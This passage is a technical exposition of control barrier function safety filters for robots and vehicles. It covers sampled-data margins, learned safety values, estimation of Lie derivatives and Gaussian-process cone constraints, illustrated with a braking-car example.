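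The car's constraint is easy to handle because the car has only one input and V is concave in distance and speed. With one input, the filter can find the bound using the quadratic formula. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025) explain in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* that if F is affine in u, a concave h gives a convex set of permitted actions. With several inputs, the boundary of that set may be curved, so a quadratic program no longer suffices, but convex solvers can still reliably find the closest permitted action.

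Obstacle avoidance usually lacks this property. A robot that must stay outside a disc may move to the left or right of the disc, but the point halfway between those two positions may lie inside it. The permitted set is then not convex, and general solvers take longer and give few guarantees of finding the best answer. Some earlier work assumes that h(F(x,u)) is concave in u, but Usevitch and colleagues point out that this is false for many common problems with convex obstacles.

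The constraint stays linear in the action when h is affine in the state and F is affine in the action. *Real-Time Safe Bipedal Robot Navigation using Linear Discrete Control Barrier Functions* (2024) meets both conditions. It uses a linear model of walking, computes the robot's heading angles in advance so that the remaining constraints are linear too, and replaces each convex obstacle with a linear barrier function, so the problem is again a quadratic program. Similarly, at each step Usevitch and colleagues find the point of the obstacle closest to the current state, draw a separating plane near it, and require the next state to stay on the same side as the current one. This requires solving two convex problems per step, and in their simulations of a two-rotor aircraft it was considerably faster and more reliable than nonconvex optimisation. But each plane also rules out free space behind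 and beside the obstacle, so the robot may have to take a longer route.

F may not be affine in the input even when the continuous dynamics are. The car's F is affine because its continuous dynamics are linear. The bicycle model with w = tan δ is control-affine in continuous time, but if the controller holds w constant for a whole step, the heading changes in proportion to w, and the position depends on the sine and cosine of the heading throughout the step. The exact next position is therefore nonlinear in w.

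### What happens between two updates

Most filters avoid the discrete-time condition. They solve the continuous-time quadratic program at each update and hold the answer until the next one. For the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s with α = 1, the program gives u = −2.5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds,

V = 4 + 0.5125 − 0.00625 = 4.506 m,

while the continuous-time promise was 5e^(−0.1) = 4.524 m. At the end of the step V is falling at 4.875 m/s, but the barrier condition at that point allows only 4.506 m/s. To keep the promise at the next update, the car would have had to brake at 2.59 m/s².

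This shortfall is harmless because V is still far above zero, but holding the action near the wall can cause a crash. If the car is stationary 2 centimetres from the wall, the constraint is 0.02 ≥ 0, so the filter permits full throttle. In continuous time, the constraint would tighten as soon as the car moved. But a controller that holds 5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds moves the car 2.5 centimetres, which is far enough to hit the wall.

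Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, close this gap with a margin ν on the constraint:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + αh(x) ≥ ν.

The margin does not depend on the chosen action, so the constraint remains linear in u. One way to choose ν is to bound how much the left side can change before the next update:

ν = T · S · (c₁ + c₂u_max + c₃).

T is the length of the step, S is the greatest speed at which the state can change, and u_max is the largest possible input. c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and αh, which limit how fast each can change with the state. For the car, with speeds up to 10 m/s, S is 11.2 and the bracket is 4.24, so ν is 4.7 m/s. The filter would require almost full braking at 15 metres.

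A less wasteful margin uses the second derivative of h. Let η bound how quickly dh/dt can fall while the controller holds an action. At a time τ into the step,

h(τ) ≥ h(0) + τ·dh/dt(0) − ½τ²η.

Setting ν = ½Tη makes the right side at least (1 − ατ)h(0) + ½ητ(T − τ), which is nonnegative at and between updates if αT ≤ 1. While the car moves forward, d²V/dt² is −u − u²/5, which has a minimum of −10 at full throttle, so η is 10 and ν is 0.5 m/s.

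| Condition at 15 m and 10 m/s | Upper bound on u | Needed from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time, no margin | −2.50 m/s² | f and g at the current state |
| Discrete-time, γ = 0.9 | −2.47 m/s² | exact next-state map F |
| Margin from second derivative | −2.75 m/s² | f and g, and a bound on d²h/dt² |
| Margin from Lipschitz constants | −4.87 m/s² | f and g, three Lipschitz constants, top speed of the state, input bound |

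Margins also shrink the usable part of the safe set. With ν = 0.5 m/s the constraint has no solution for the car when V is below 0.5 m, because even full braking only holds V constant. Breeden and colleagues prove that a permitted action always exists for short enough steps if, everywhere in the safe set, some action satisfies the original condition with a fixed amount to spare. V does not meet this requirement at the edge of the largest safe set, where full braking satisfies the condition with nothing to spare, so a designer who wants the margin must give up some of that set.

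In simulations by Breeden and colleagues, the choice of margin determined whether a robot reached its goal. The robot set its forward speed and turning rate every 0.1 seconds and had to pass an obstacle. It turned away from its target when the margins came from Lipschitz constants. With the second-derivative margin, it passed through a corridor 0.3 units wide, which the best of the other methods failed to do. The smallest achievable buffer at the edge of the safe set was 0.54 units for the Lipschitz margin and 0.013 units for the second-derivative margin. Making the time steps ten times shorter reduced the Lipschitz buffer by a factor of ten and the second-derivative buffer by a factor of a hundred.

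*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead only keeps the system within a set slightly larger than the safe set. The system never leaves this larger set if sampling is fast enough that the error caused by holding the action constant between samples stays below some bound. The designer then has to make sure the added strip is harmless, for example by treating the wall as slightly closer than it is.

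Later versions also use constants of the model. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) multiplies the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and αh by a bound on the distance between the true state and the last estimate. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of constants for several cooperating machines. Even *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2021), which works from a data set because f and g are unknown, assumes the designer knows their Lipschitz constants.

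## What a learned safety value leaves undetermined

All the filters so far need a model of the dynamics, or at least some of its constants. A safety critic can learn the safety value without either. But the designer still cannot write down the linear constraint, because the value alone is not enough to determine how each action changes it.

### Training a critic from transitions

A transition records one time step: the state x, the action u, the next state x' and a margin. The learning algorithm stores many transitions in a replay buffer, draws them at random and adjusts the critic so that its output for x and u moves towards the target

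(1−ρ)ℓ(x') + ρ·min{ℓ(x'), Q(x',u')}.

Here u' is the action the current policy would choose in x', and the training discount ρ is slightly below one. Oh and colleagues use this target, with a disturbance as an extra input, to train the critic for a simulated four-legged robot. They take the Q in the target from a slowly updated copy of the critic, so that the target does not shift with every update to the critic itself. A second network, the actor, meanwhile learns to choose the actions with the highest Q.

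Take a transition in which the car coasts from 15 metres at 10 m/s. After 0.1 seconds it is at 14 metres with the same speed. If the critic already assigns the correct value of 4 m to full braking from there, then with ρ = 0.99 the target is

0.01 · 14 + 0.99 · 4 = 4.10 m,

close to the exact value of 4 m. The calculation uses neither f nor g. The dynamics affect it only through the recorded next state.

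Because this target starts from ℓ(x') rather than ℓ(x), the critic learns V(F(x,u)), the smallest margin from the next state onwards. The Q defined earlier is the smaller of this output and ℓ(x). In *Safety with Agency*, Oh and colleagues store the current margin in each transition instead.

The discount rules out useless solutions to the safety Bellman equation. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-OCBF* that without it, any constant c below every margin ℓ(x) satisfies the equation, because min{ℓ(x), c} = c in every state. With the discount, c would have to equal (1−ρ)ℓ(x) + ρc, which requires ℓ(x) = c in every state. The discount also introduces some bias into the learned safe set.

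The critic also needs transitions from dangerous states, which can be rare. In *Safety with Agency*, the racing simulator puts the car back on the track at a standstill after each failure. Oh and colleagues therefore first used a policy trained for performance to bring the car up to speed, then used adversarial and random manoeuvres to push it towards the edge of the safe set. Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks on one machine.

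### When the result is V and when it is Q

Training an actor and a critic together produces Q, because the actor can only improve if the critic's output depends on the action. Evaluating Q at the actor's action then gives V as well. A designer who solves the safety Bellman equation on a grid and stores one number per state has only V.

The same is true of a designer who trains a network that takes only the state as input. Tayal and colleagues do this with a fixed set of demonstrations. They avoid maximising over all actions, because the network's estimates would be unreliable for actions missing from the data. Their loss function gives underestimates a weight τ and overestimates a weight 1−τ. Suppose that half of the demonstrations in some state show braking, with a target of 5 m, and the other half show coasting, with a target of 4 m. Ordinary least squares would give 4.5 m, but τ = 0.9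 gives 4.9 m. The network thus comes close to the value of the best demonstrated action without receiving an action as input.

### The safety value as a barrier function

Once V is available, the designer no longer has to search for a barrier function. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, show this using the continuous-time version of the safety Bellman equation. Without disturbances and over an unlimited horizon, it reads

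min{ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of dV/dt} = 0.

Neither term can be negative. The first therefore gives V ≤ ℓ, so the set where V ≥ 0 contains no failures. The second means that some action keeps V from falling. Wherever V ≥ 0,

max over u of dV/dt ≥ 0 ≥ −αV(x),

which is the barrier condition for any positive α. This is why a differentiable V is a valid barrier function for the largest safe set, as Hsu and colleagues noted.

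Choi and colleagues also construct a value with the decay rate built in:

B(x) = max over controls of min over s of e^(αs)ℓ(x(s)),

where s is the time from now, up to a chosen horizon. The factor e^(αs) is positive and cannot change the sign of a margin, so B has the same safe set as the ordinary value over that horizon. But the optimal policy for B may let the margin shrink at the rate α in places where the optimal policy for V would not let it shrink at all. The filter that they build on B is again a quadratic program that needs a known input matrix.

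V and B may not be differentiable everywhere. If a car can avoid an obstacle equally well by swerving left or right, V can have a kink at that state. Choi and colleagues note that the value is differentiable at almost every state, and they replace the gradient with generalised slopes at the rest. In one simulation, they used the unlimited-horizon V for a car with a limited turning rate. This V has kinks, but the car's path did not cross any, so the simulation does not test what happens at them.

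A system can leave the safe set even if the barrier condition holds almost everywhere. For example, suppose a glider at height y sinks at 0.5 m/s whatever the controller does, and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. Its barrier function is h = y − |x|, where x is its signed distance from a centre line. Anywhere off the line, steering towards it makes h rise at 0.5 m/s, so the condition holds. On the line, no sideways movement can raise h, and the glider sinks out of the safe set.

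Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, give a condition that excludes this case. A continuous function h is a viscosity CBF if, at every state with h > 0, every smooth function φ that touches h from above satisfies

max over u of ∇φ(x) · dx/dt ≥ −αh(x).

For the glider, φ = y touches h from above on the centre line. This φ decreases at 0.5 m/s under every action, so the condition fails once αh is below 0.5. Where two evasive manoeuvres give the same value, V is locally the larger of two functions, so its kink points downwards. No smooth function can touch such a kink from above, so the kink adds no condition.

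Hirsch and colleagues prove that viscosity CBFs are exactly the continuous functions that provide the barrier guarantee. The guarantee is that from any state with h > 0, some control keeps h above a curve that starts arbitrarily close below the current h and falls at the allowed rate. They also prove that a continuous, nonnegative function is a viscosity CBF for every decay rate exactly when it equals the safety value computed with that function as the margin. A continuous V has this property once its negative values are set to zero, because the controller can keep V from falling by more than an arbitrarily small amount. They leave to future work the question of exactly when computing over ever longer horizons produces a viscosity CBF.

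### One value, opposite safe actions

In *Safety with Agency*, Oh and colleagues note that earlier barrier filters used a dynamics model both to construct the barrier function and to enforce its constraint at run time. Learning V removes the need for a model only in constructing the barrier function.

To see why, return to the car with an unknown brake gain, but allow the gain b to be negative too. Let

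dv/dt = bu,

and choose the limits on u so that the car can still reach every acceleration from −5 to 5 m/s². The car needs the same distance to stop whatever b is, so V is still d − v²/10. At 15 metres and 10 m/s it is 5 m and its gradient is (1, −2). But the rate of change of V under an action u is

dV/dt = −10 − 2bu,

which depends on b. With α = 1 the barrier condition requires bu ≤ −2.5.

| b | Limits on u | V | Gradient of V | Safe actions under the barrier condition |
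|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 to 5 | 5 m | (1, −2) | u ≤ −2.5 |
| −1 | −5 to 5 | 5 m | (1, −2) | u ≥ 2.5 |
| 2 | −2.5 to 2.5 | 5 m | (1, −2) | u ≤ −1.25 |
| 0.5 | −10 to 10 | 5 m | (1, −2) | u ≤ −5 |

The cars with b = 1 and b = −1 have the same value function, gradient, margin and input limits, but no action satisfies the condition for both. A rule that chooses an action from these quantities alone must choose the same action for both cars, so it violates the condition for at least one of them. More training data or a larger network cannot help, because V is already exact in this example.

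If a designer assumes b = 1 when b is −1, the filter outputs −2.5 and the car accelerates at 2.5 m/s². V then falls at 15 m/s, but the condition allows at most 5 m/s. As V falls, the filter outputs a more negative u, which makes the car accelerate harder. V reaches zero in less than a third of a second, and soon afterwards even full braking could not prevent a crash.

Machine-learning software uses automatic differentiation to compute exact derivatives of a network. Applied to V, it gives the slopes in distance and speed, but not in u, because u is not an input of V. To get a slope in u, the designer would have to differentiate V(F(x,u)), which requires a differentiable model of F.

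The ambiguity comes from the maximum over actions in the equation for V. This maximum depends on which rates of change the car can reach, but not on which action produces which rate. For the car, the equation reduces to −10 − 2bu = 0 for the best action. If the designer knows the rest of the model and the limits on u, they can work out the size of b but not its sign. With two inputs, such as a brake and a steering wheel, they generally cannot work out the size of either input's effect, because many combinations of effect sizes give the same maximum.

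The method of Tayal and colleagues has the same limitation. Their barrier loss uses x, x' and the margin, but not the recorded action, so training would produce the same barrier function if the sign of every action in the data set were reversed. They therefore train a separate model of f and g, which does use the actions, to obtain the Lie derivatives for their quadratic program.

### Small errors in value, large errors in slope

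Even a designer who knows f and g needs an accurate gradient of V. Training does not ensure one, since the losses above compare values and contain no term for slopes. If a learned value differs from the exact one by the ripple

0.01·sin(100x),

where x is one of the state variables, the value is off by at most 0.01, but the slope is off by up to 100 · 0.01 = 1.

Adding this ripple to the car's V as a function of speed changes the value by at most a centimetre. At 10 m/s the slope in speed should be −2, but it can now be anything from −3 to −1, depending on where the speed falls on the ripple. For the ordinary car, with b = 1, the constraint at 15 metres then ranges from u ≤ −1.67 to u ≤ −5. The first bound is too weak, because at −1.67 m/s² the exact V falls at 6.7 m/s. The second requires full braking. The speeds that give these two slopes are only about 0.03 m/s apart, so a car braking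 at 2.5 m/s² passes from one to the other in about a hundredth of a second, and the filter's command can change just as fast.

At lower speeds the ripple can reverse the constraint. At 5.1 metres from the wall and 4 m/s, V is 3.5 m and its slope in speed is −0.8. The correct constraint is u ≤ −0.625. If the ripple rises most steeply at this speed, the learned slope is +0.2 and the constraint becomes

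−4 + 0.2u + 3.5 ≥ 0, so u ≥ 2.5 m/s².

The filter would make the car accelerate towards the wall, although the learned value at this state is exactly right.

Comparing values over a time step is much less sensitive to this error. The ripple changes each value by at most 0.01 m, so it changes the difference between two values by at most 0.02 m. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, that changes the estimated rate by at most 0.2 m/s. The same ripple can change the dV/dt computed from the gradient by 5 m/s at full braking.

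Sensor noise adds to the problem. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that a barrier filter assumes the state is known exactly, while real systems often have only noisy or estimated values. An error of 0.03 m/s in the measured speed changes the slope of the exact V by only 0.006, but it can change the slope of V with the ripple by 2.

### Latent and partly observed states

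Some robots have no measured state and rely on cameras. A network compresses the images into a latent state, a list of numbers that need not have physical meaning. The margin is also a function of this latent state, and its sign indicates whether the robot has failed. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that current methods of this kind produce values incompatible with barrier filtering. One reason is that a margin can have the correct sign everywhere and still be far too steep. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of the value grows in proportion to that of the margin.

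Suppose we replace the margin d in the car example with min{1, 10d}, which is negative in the same states but stops increasing 10 centimetres from the wall. The safety value becomes min{1, 10V}. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, this is 1 and its gradient is zero, so the constraint reduces to 1 ≥ 0 and the filter allows full throttle. The filter intervenes only once the original V is below 10 centimetres, and at 10 m/s it then immediately requires braking of at least 4.95 m/s². If it acts only every 0.1 seconds, it may not work at all, because V falls by a metre per step when the car coasts at that speed.

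Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a smooth barrier function requires a smooth margin. They tested their method, LatentCBF, in simulation and on a real robot that manipulated objects using camera images. LatentCBF intervened smoothly and doubled the task completion rate compared with earlier switching filters.

In a partly observed system, the critic's input may not have a time derivative. The racing critic in *Safety with Agency* receives 133 numbers, most of which come from the last four time steps. The numbers include the distances to the track boundary in 11 directions, the selected gear and whether the nearest opponent is braking. To compute dV/dt from the gradient, a filter would need the rate of change of every entry under the proposed action. But the gear changes in discrete steps, and the opponent's braking depends on another driver. A measured distance can also jump when the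 line of sight passes the edge of a bend. For these inputs, a designer cannot write the dynamics as f(x) + g(x)u without replacing the observation with a different state.

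## Estimating the missing terms and keeping the quadratic program

To find the permitted action closest to the task action, the quadratic program needs the coefficients of its constraint at the current state. It does not need f and g as such. For a system with n state variables and m inputs, f and g together have n(1+m) entries, while L_f h and L_g h have only 1+m. A drone with 12 state variables and 4 inputs has 60 entries but 5 coefficients. For the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s, the coefficients are the −10 and the −2 in

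dh/dt = −10 − 2u.

A designer with a learned safety value and no equations can therefore try to estimate from data the terms that the value leaves undetermined.

In principle, two observations per state with different actions are enough to determine L_f h and L_g h. Suppose the car passes through 15 metres and 10 m/s twice, once coasting and once braking fully. If h falls at 10 m/s the first time and stays constant the second time, −10 − 2u is the only line through both points. If the driver coasts both times, the data determine L_f h but not L_g h. Recordings of a controller that always takes the same action k(x) in state x determine only the sum L_f h + L_g h k(x), so without further assumptions the actions in the data have to vary. Careful drivers all brake in front of a wall, so safe demonstrations may not vary much in the states where the safety constraint matters.

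### Learning a control-affine model

Tayal and colleagues obtain f and g for their V-OCBF filter from a second network, which predicts the next state as

x' = x + (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u)Δt,

and training minimises the squared distance between this prediction and the recorded next state. At run time the filter multiplies the gradient of the learned barrier function by f̂ and ĝ and puts the two products into the quadratic program.

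Such a model describes the change over a whole time step. For the car and steps of 0.1 seconds, f̂ = (−v, 0) and ĝ = (−0.05, 1) fit the data exactly. The −0.05 appears because a car that accelerates during the step covers a little more distance. With the gradient (1, −2), L_g h becomes −2.05 and the constraint becomes u ≤ −2.44. The discrete-time condition with γ = 0.9 gives the same bound without its small quadratic term.

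Tayal and colleagues use the model only in the filter and not for training the barrier function. Training the barrier function with it would require next states for actions that nobody recorded, where the model may be badly wrong. They tested this choice on a simulated ground vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle, with 500 episodes for each combination:

| Barrier function learned from | Lie derivatives computed with | Safe episodes | Reward |
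|---|---|---|---|
| recorded transitions | learned model | 98.28% | 54.93 |
| recorded transitions | true dynamics | 99.52% | 55.91 |
| learned model | learned model | 94.64% | 46.40 |

They conclude that the quadratic program tolerates moderate model errors. Still, the share of unsafe episodes more than triples, from 0.48% to 1.72%, when the learned model replaces the true dynamics, although each figure has a spread of over half a percentage point. Some episodes fail even with the true dynamics because the barrier function and its gradient are still learned.

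For comparison, a policy that only imitated the demonstrations was safe in 48.92% of episodes, and the best competing method was safe in 95.78%. On simulated walking and swimming robots with a speed limit, V-OCBF again had the fewest violations. Tayal and colleagues nevertheless describe the guarantees as empirical. Their proof covers one step and assumes that the barrier function and its Lie derivatives are exact.

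### The effect of an error in the coefficients

An error in L_f h shifts the left side of the constraint by the same amount for every action, so the filter can subtract the largest possible error from that side and the program stays quadratic.

An error in L_g h is harder to handle because the action multiplies it. Suppose the true L_g h differs from the estimate by a vector e of length at most δ. The rate of change of h then differs from the estimate by eᵀu. In the worst case e points in exactly the opposite direction to u, and the difference is −δ‖u‖. To satisfy the barrier condition for every possible e, the filter has to enforce

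L_f h + L_g h u − δ‖u‖ + αh ≥ 0,

where L_f h and L_g h are now the estimates.

With two or more inputs, ‖u‖ is the square root of a sum of squares, so the permitted set is still convex but its boundary is generally curved. Finding its closest point to the task action is a second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle reliably, but the simple projection formula no longer applies. If the designer instead bounds the error of each coefficient separately by δᵢ, the worst case is −Σδᵢ|uᵢ|. One extra variable per input makes this expression linear, so the program remains quadratic.

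The car has only one input, so ‖u‖ is |u|. At 15 metres and 10 m/s with α = 1, the constraint is

−10 − 2u − δ|u| + 5 ≥ 0, so u ≤ −5/(2 − δ).

With δ = 0.5 this tightens the bound from −2.5 to −3.33 m/s². At δ = 1 it requires full braking, and for any larger δ the program is infeasible, although the car could still stop with 5 metres to spare. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the bound is −10/(2 − δ), so any δ above zero makes the program infeasible. At speeds above 5δ, the program has a solution only where αh ≥ 5δ. With δ = 0.5 and α = 1, this rules out the last 2.5 metres of stopping margin. Doubling α would halve that distance, but the car would then brake later.

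This may look like excessive caution. But L_g h at 10 m/s is −2k if the brake gain is k, so δ = 0.5 means that k lies somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25. If k is 0.75, full braking slows the car by only 3.75 m/s², and a car at h = 0 will hit the wall. The program has no solution there because h = d − v²/10 assumes brakes that the car may not have. A designer could instead use

h = d − v²/7.5,

which full braking keeps from falling for every k in the range. This makes the program feasible everywhere in the new, smaller safe set. The price is earlier braking: at 15 metres and 10 m/s the new h is only 1.67 m, and the filter requires u ≤ −4.17 m/s².

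If the designer instead learned V on the real car, the car's brakes are strong enough by construction. δ then reflects only what the designer doesn't know, and more data can make the program feasible again.

### Gaussian processes and the cone constraint

The cone constraint requires a value for δ, and a network trained to minimise prediction error does not provide one. Many researchers have therefore used Gaussian process regression, which uses the data to compute an estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

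Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined it with a barrier filter to protect a reinforcement learning algorithm during training. They assume that the next state is

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + w(x),

where the designer knows f and g but not w. A Gaussian process learns w from the differences between the recorded next states and those that f and g predict. With a linear barrier function h = pᵀx + p₀, mean estimate μ and standard deviation σ, the constraint is

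pᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u + μ(x)) + p₀ − 2|p|ᵀσ(x) ≥ γh(x).

The factor 2 corresponds to 95% confidence. Because the uncertainty term does not contain u, the program stays quadratic.

The program stays quadratic only because Cheng and colleagues assume that g is exact. For the car, their method could learn the effect of a headwind or a slope, but not of worn brakes, because that effect depends on how hard the driver brakes.

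If the constraint has no solution, a slack variable relaxes it at a very high penalty. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the slack never exceeds ε, the system stays in the larger set

h ≥ −ε/(1 − γ)

with the probability of the confidence bound. With γ = 0.9 and a slack of 5 centimetres, the system may therefore end up half a metre outside the safe set. They tested the method in simulation on a pendulum and on a car in a line of vehicles, and report that both stayed safe throughout learning. The cost of Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of data points, so they trained it only on the latest thousand or so.

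Dhiman and colleagues also treat g as unknown. This makes the regression harder, because a measurement of dx/dt gives only the sum f(x) + g(x)u. They therefore estimate f and g jointly, as one matrix, and assume that the uncertainty has the same shape in every column. Compared with a more general model, this reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of n³, where n is the number of state variables (1,728 for n = 12), and they found no significant loss of accuracy.

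Under this model, the left side of the barrier condition has a normal distribution. Its mean m(u) is linear in the action, and its standard deviation s(u) is the length of a vector that is linear in the action. The requirement that the condition hold with probability P becomes

m(u) − c(P)·s(u) ≥ 0,

where c(P) is 0 for 50%, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. This is again a cone constraint. If the designer knows the car's L_f h, and the estimate of L_g h has a standard deviation of 0.25, a required probability of 97.7% gives c = 2. The effective δ is then 0.5, and the bound is again −3.33 m/s².

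At a required probability of 50%, the uncertainty term disappears, and the cone program becomes the ordinary quadratic program with the mean estimates as coefficients. So if a filter treats estimated coefficients as exact, every action it corrects lies on the boundary of the estimated constraint and, if the errors are symmetric, violates the true condition half the time. The severity of the violation depends on the size of the error.

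A filter must also keep the system safe until its next update. Dhiman and colleagues require a margin at the update and compute how long the action remains acceptable. The computation uses a Lipschitz constant of the learned dynamics, which is valid only with some probability. If that probability is 99%, the condition must hold with 96% probability at the update to hold with 95% probability over the interval. The 95% applies to each interval separately, not to a whole drive.

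Capone and colleagues use a bound that holds for all states, actions and amounts of data at once. With a chosen probability, the error in each predicted component of dx/dt never exceeds β standard deviations, where β grows slowly with the number of data points. To compute β, the designer must supply an upper limit on a norm that measures how complicated the unknown part of the dynamics is. If the cone program always has a solution and its controller is Lipschitz continuous, the system stays in the safe set with at least the chosen probability.

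With little data, the program will often have no solution. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that a human could then take over or provide more training data. Capone and colleagues have the filter collect the data itself. Whenever the program is infeasible, the filter applies the action with the highest plausible dh/dt, which is the estimate plus the uncertainty. Either h then rises or falls slowly enough, or the measurement reduces the uncertainty about that action. Capone and colleagues prove that with enough measurements the program becomes feasible before the state can reach the edge of the safe set.

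Suppose the designer of the car with unknown pedals knows that V is 5 metres at a distance of 15 metres and a speed of 10 m/s, but not whether a positive u accelerates or brakes. Under the bound that Capone and colleagues use, V cannot fall faster than 25 m/s at speeds up to 10 m/s, so the car has at least 0.2 seconds before V reaches zero. To collect 100 measurements in this time, the filter must take one every 2 milliseconds. If its first guess is full throttle, the car loses 4 centimetres of stopping margin. With little measurement noise, the first measurement is enough to identify the brake.

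Even this experiment would be fatal at V = 0. Capone and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that in every state some action satisfies the barrier condition by at least a fixed margin. The car's V does not meet this assumption at the edge of the safe set. Their method also needs a valid barrier function to be supplied in advance.

They tested it on a simulated cruise control with no prior model. The filter started with ten measurements, which it used to set the regression's parameters. The program was often infeasible at first, but after about six seconds the filter no longer needed to explore, and h stayed positive for the whole 100 seconds. The filter could take a measurement every 10 microseconds, 15 times as often as the electric motor drive of Wabersich and colleagues needs a new command. At lower rates, this form of exploration sometimes failed, and a version with random actions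 failed more often.

### Learning the error of a nominal model

Designers rarely start from nothing. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) argue that assuming no knowledge of the dynamics is too restrictive, because engineers often have an approximate model. They can use it to compute most of dh/dt and learn only the rest:

dh/dt = L_f̂ h + L_ĝ h u + Δ₀(x) + Δ₁(x)u.

Here f̂ and ĝ are the nominal model. The designer estimates the other two terms, called the remainder, from the difference between the measured and predicted dh/dt. The remainder has only 1+m unknown functions, and the constraint stays linear in u.

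Take again the car whose brake gain is 0.8 although the filter assumes 1. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, h falls at 6 m/s instead of the predicted 5 m/s, so the remainder is −1. When the car coasts, the remainder is zero. The line through these two points is 0.4u, and the corrected constraint

−10 − 2u + 0.4u + 5 ≥ 0

gives u ≤ −3.125 m/s², which is the right bound for the real car.

If the designer lets the remainder depend on the state alone, a network trained on data recorded while the filter was braking would learn the value −1. The constraint would become u ≤ −3, which is still too weak. On the next drive the remainder would be −1.2 and the bound −3.1, and with each round of retraining the bound would get closer to −3.125. For a car with reversed pedals, the same procedure would move the bound further from the right answer with each round. A designer who cannot be sure of the sign of the input's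 effect therefore has to learn Δ₁ as well.

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) apply the decomposition to barrier functions whose first derivative does not contain the input u. They prove that the remainder does not depend on u in any derivative before the one where u first appears. For the distance to the wall, that is the first derivative, −v. In the derivative that contains u, an error in the input matrix generally makes the remainder depend on u too. They train a neural network to predict the remainder, and in simulation their filter steered a wheeled robot past fixed and moving obstacles despite wrong model parameters.

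The result requires the nominal model and the real system to have the same relative degree. This is often plausible, but it can fail, as in the bicycle models discussed earlier, where leaving out slip makes the steering rate appear one derivative later. A designer who leaves slip out of the nominal model and learns the remainder in the second derivative as a function of the state alone would miss the effect of steering.

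Dai and colleagues start from a nominal model and a conservative handmade barrier function, and learn corrections to f, g and h. The correction to h can be trained by penalising h wherever it is negative at a safe state or positive at an unsafe one, but an h that is zero everywhere incurs no penalty. Its gradient is also zero, so both Lie derivatives vanish and the constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0, which permits every input. Another part of the training, based on the barrier condition, keeps h from becoming exactly zero, but Dai and colleagues found that it stayed close to zero over much of the state space. They therefore require h to grow with the distance to the constraint boundary. They tested the method in simulation on three systems, including the double integrator, which has the same kind of dynamics as the car.

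### Learning the constraint itself

A designer can also skip the dynamics and train a network that takes the state and returns the half-space of permitted actions. Lavanakul and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as discriminating hyperplanes. Kim and Kim, whose method competes with this one, say that a designer without prior knowledge about safety has to train the network by reinforcement learning, with survival time as the reward. They expect this to make the filter conservative. That is plausible, because a half-space that permits only full braking also keeps the car out of the wall, and survival time alone does not reward a larger half-space.

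Kim and Kim's Deep QP Safety Filter ties the half-space to the safety value instead. One network learns V(x). Another learns the rate at which V changes under each action, in the form

R(x,u) = a(x)u − max over u' of a(x)u' + r(x).

The row of numbers a(x) plays the role of L_g V, and r(x) is the rate under the best action. For the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s, a is −2, the maximum of −2u' over the allowed actions is 10, and r is 0 because full braking holds V constant. Hence R = −2u − 10, as the chain rule gave with known dynamics. The filter then solves the usual quadratic program with the constraint

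R(x,u) + αV(x) ≥ 0.

This form uses what the designer already knows from the continuous-time safety Bellman equation, which is that the best action keeps V exactly constant wherever V is below the current margin. So r must be zero there, or a small known correction if training uses a discount. For the moving car, only a is left to learn, and V does not determine it.

The training data are transitions, each with the margins before and after the step. With the training discount ρ, the value network moves towards

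min{ℓ(x), (1−ρ)ℓ(x) + ρV(x')} − Δt·q(x,u).

Here q is never positive, and it measures how fast the recorded action loses safety value compared with the best action. Subtracting it adds back what the recorded action lost, so the network can learn the value of the best behaviour from arbitrary actions. If the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, V falls from 5 m to 4 m and q is −10 m/s. With ρ close to one, the target is

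4 + 0.1 · 10 = 5 m,

the correct value of the state before the step.

The rate network moves towards

[min{ℓ(x'), (1−ρ)ℓ(x') + ρV(x') + ρΔt·max over u' of R(x',u')} − V(x)]/Δt.

For the coasting car, the best next action holds V constant, so the target is (4 − 5)/0.1 = −10 m/s, again the correct rate. Full braking gives a target of 0 and full throttle gives −20.5. The best-fit line through the three points has a slope of −2.05. This slope depends on which action was recorded with each target. If the pedals were reversed, the same targets would be paired with the opposite actions and the slope would be +2.05.

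The rate network learns from differences between values, so the filter does not have to differentiate the value network. As the ripple example showed, this makes the filter less sensitive to small errors in V, as long as the steps are not too short. In a step of 0.005 seconds, two value errors of a centimetre each can change the rate by 4 m/s. In Kim and Kim's test on a double integrator with a limit on each side, the networks still came close to the exact solution for all step lengths from 0.1 down to 0.005 seconds, including where the slope of V jumps.

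Kim and Kim prove that each of the two updates converges if the other network stays fixed. Each update multiplies the remaining error by at most ρ. In practice both networks change together, which the proofs do not cover. The guaranteed reduction in error also becomes small late in training, as ρ rises from about 0.905 to 0.9999.

After training, the quadratic program had a solution in all of a million calls on a double integrator, an inverted pendulum and an inverted double pendulum. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it had no solution in 2,343 of a million calls. When there is no solution, the filter applies the action that maximises a(x)u, which for the car would be full braking.

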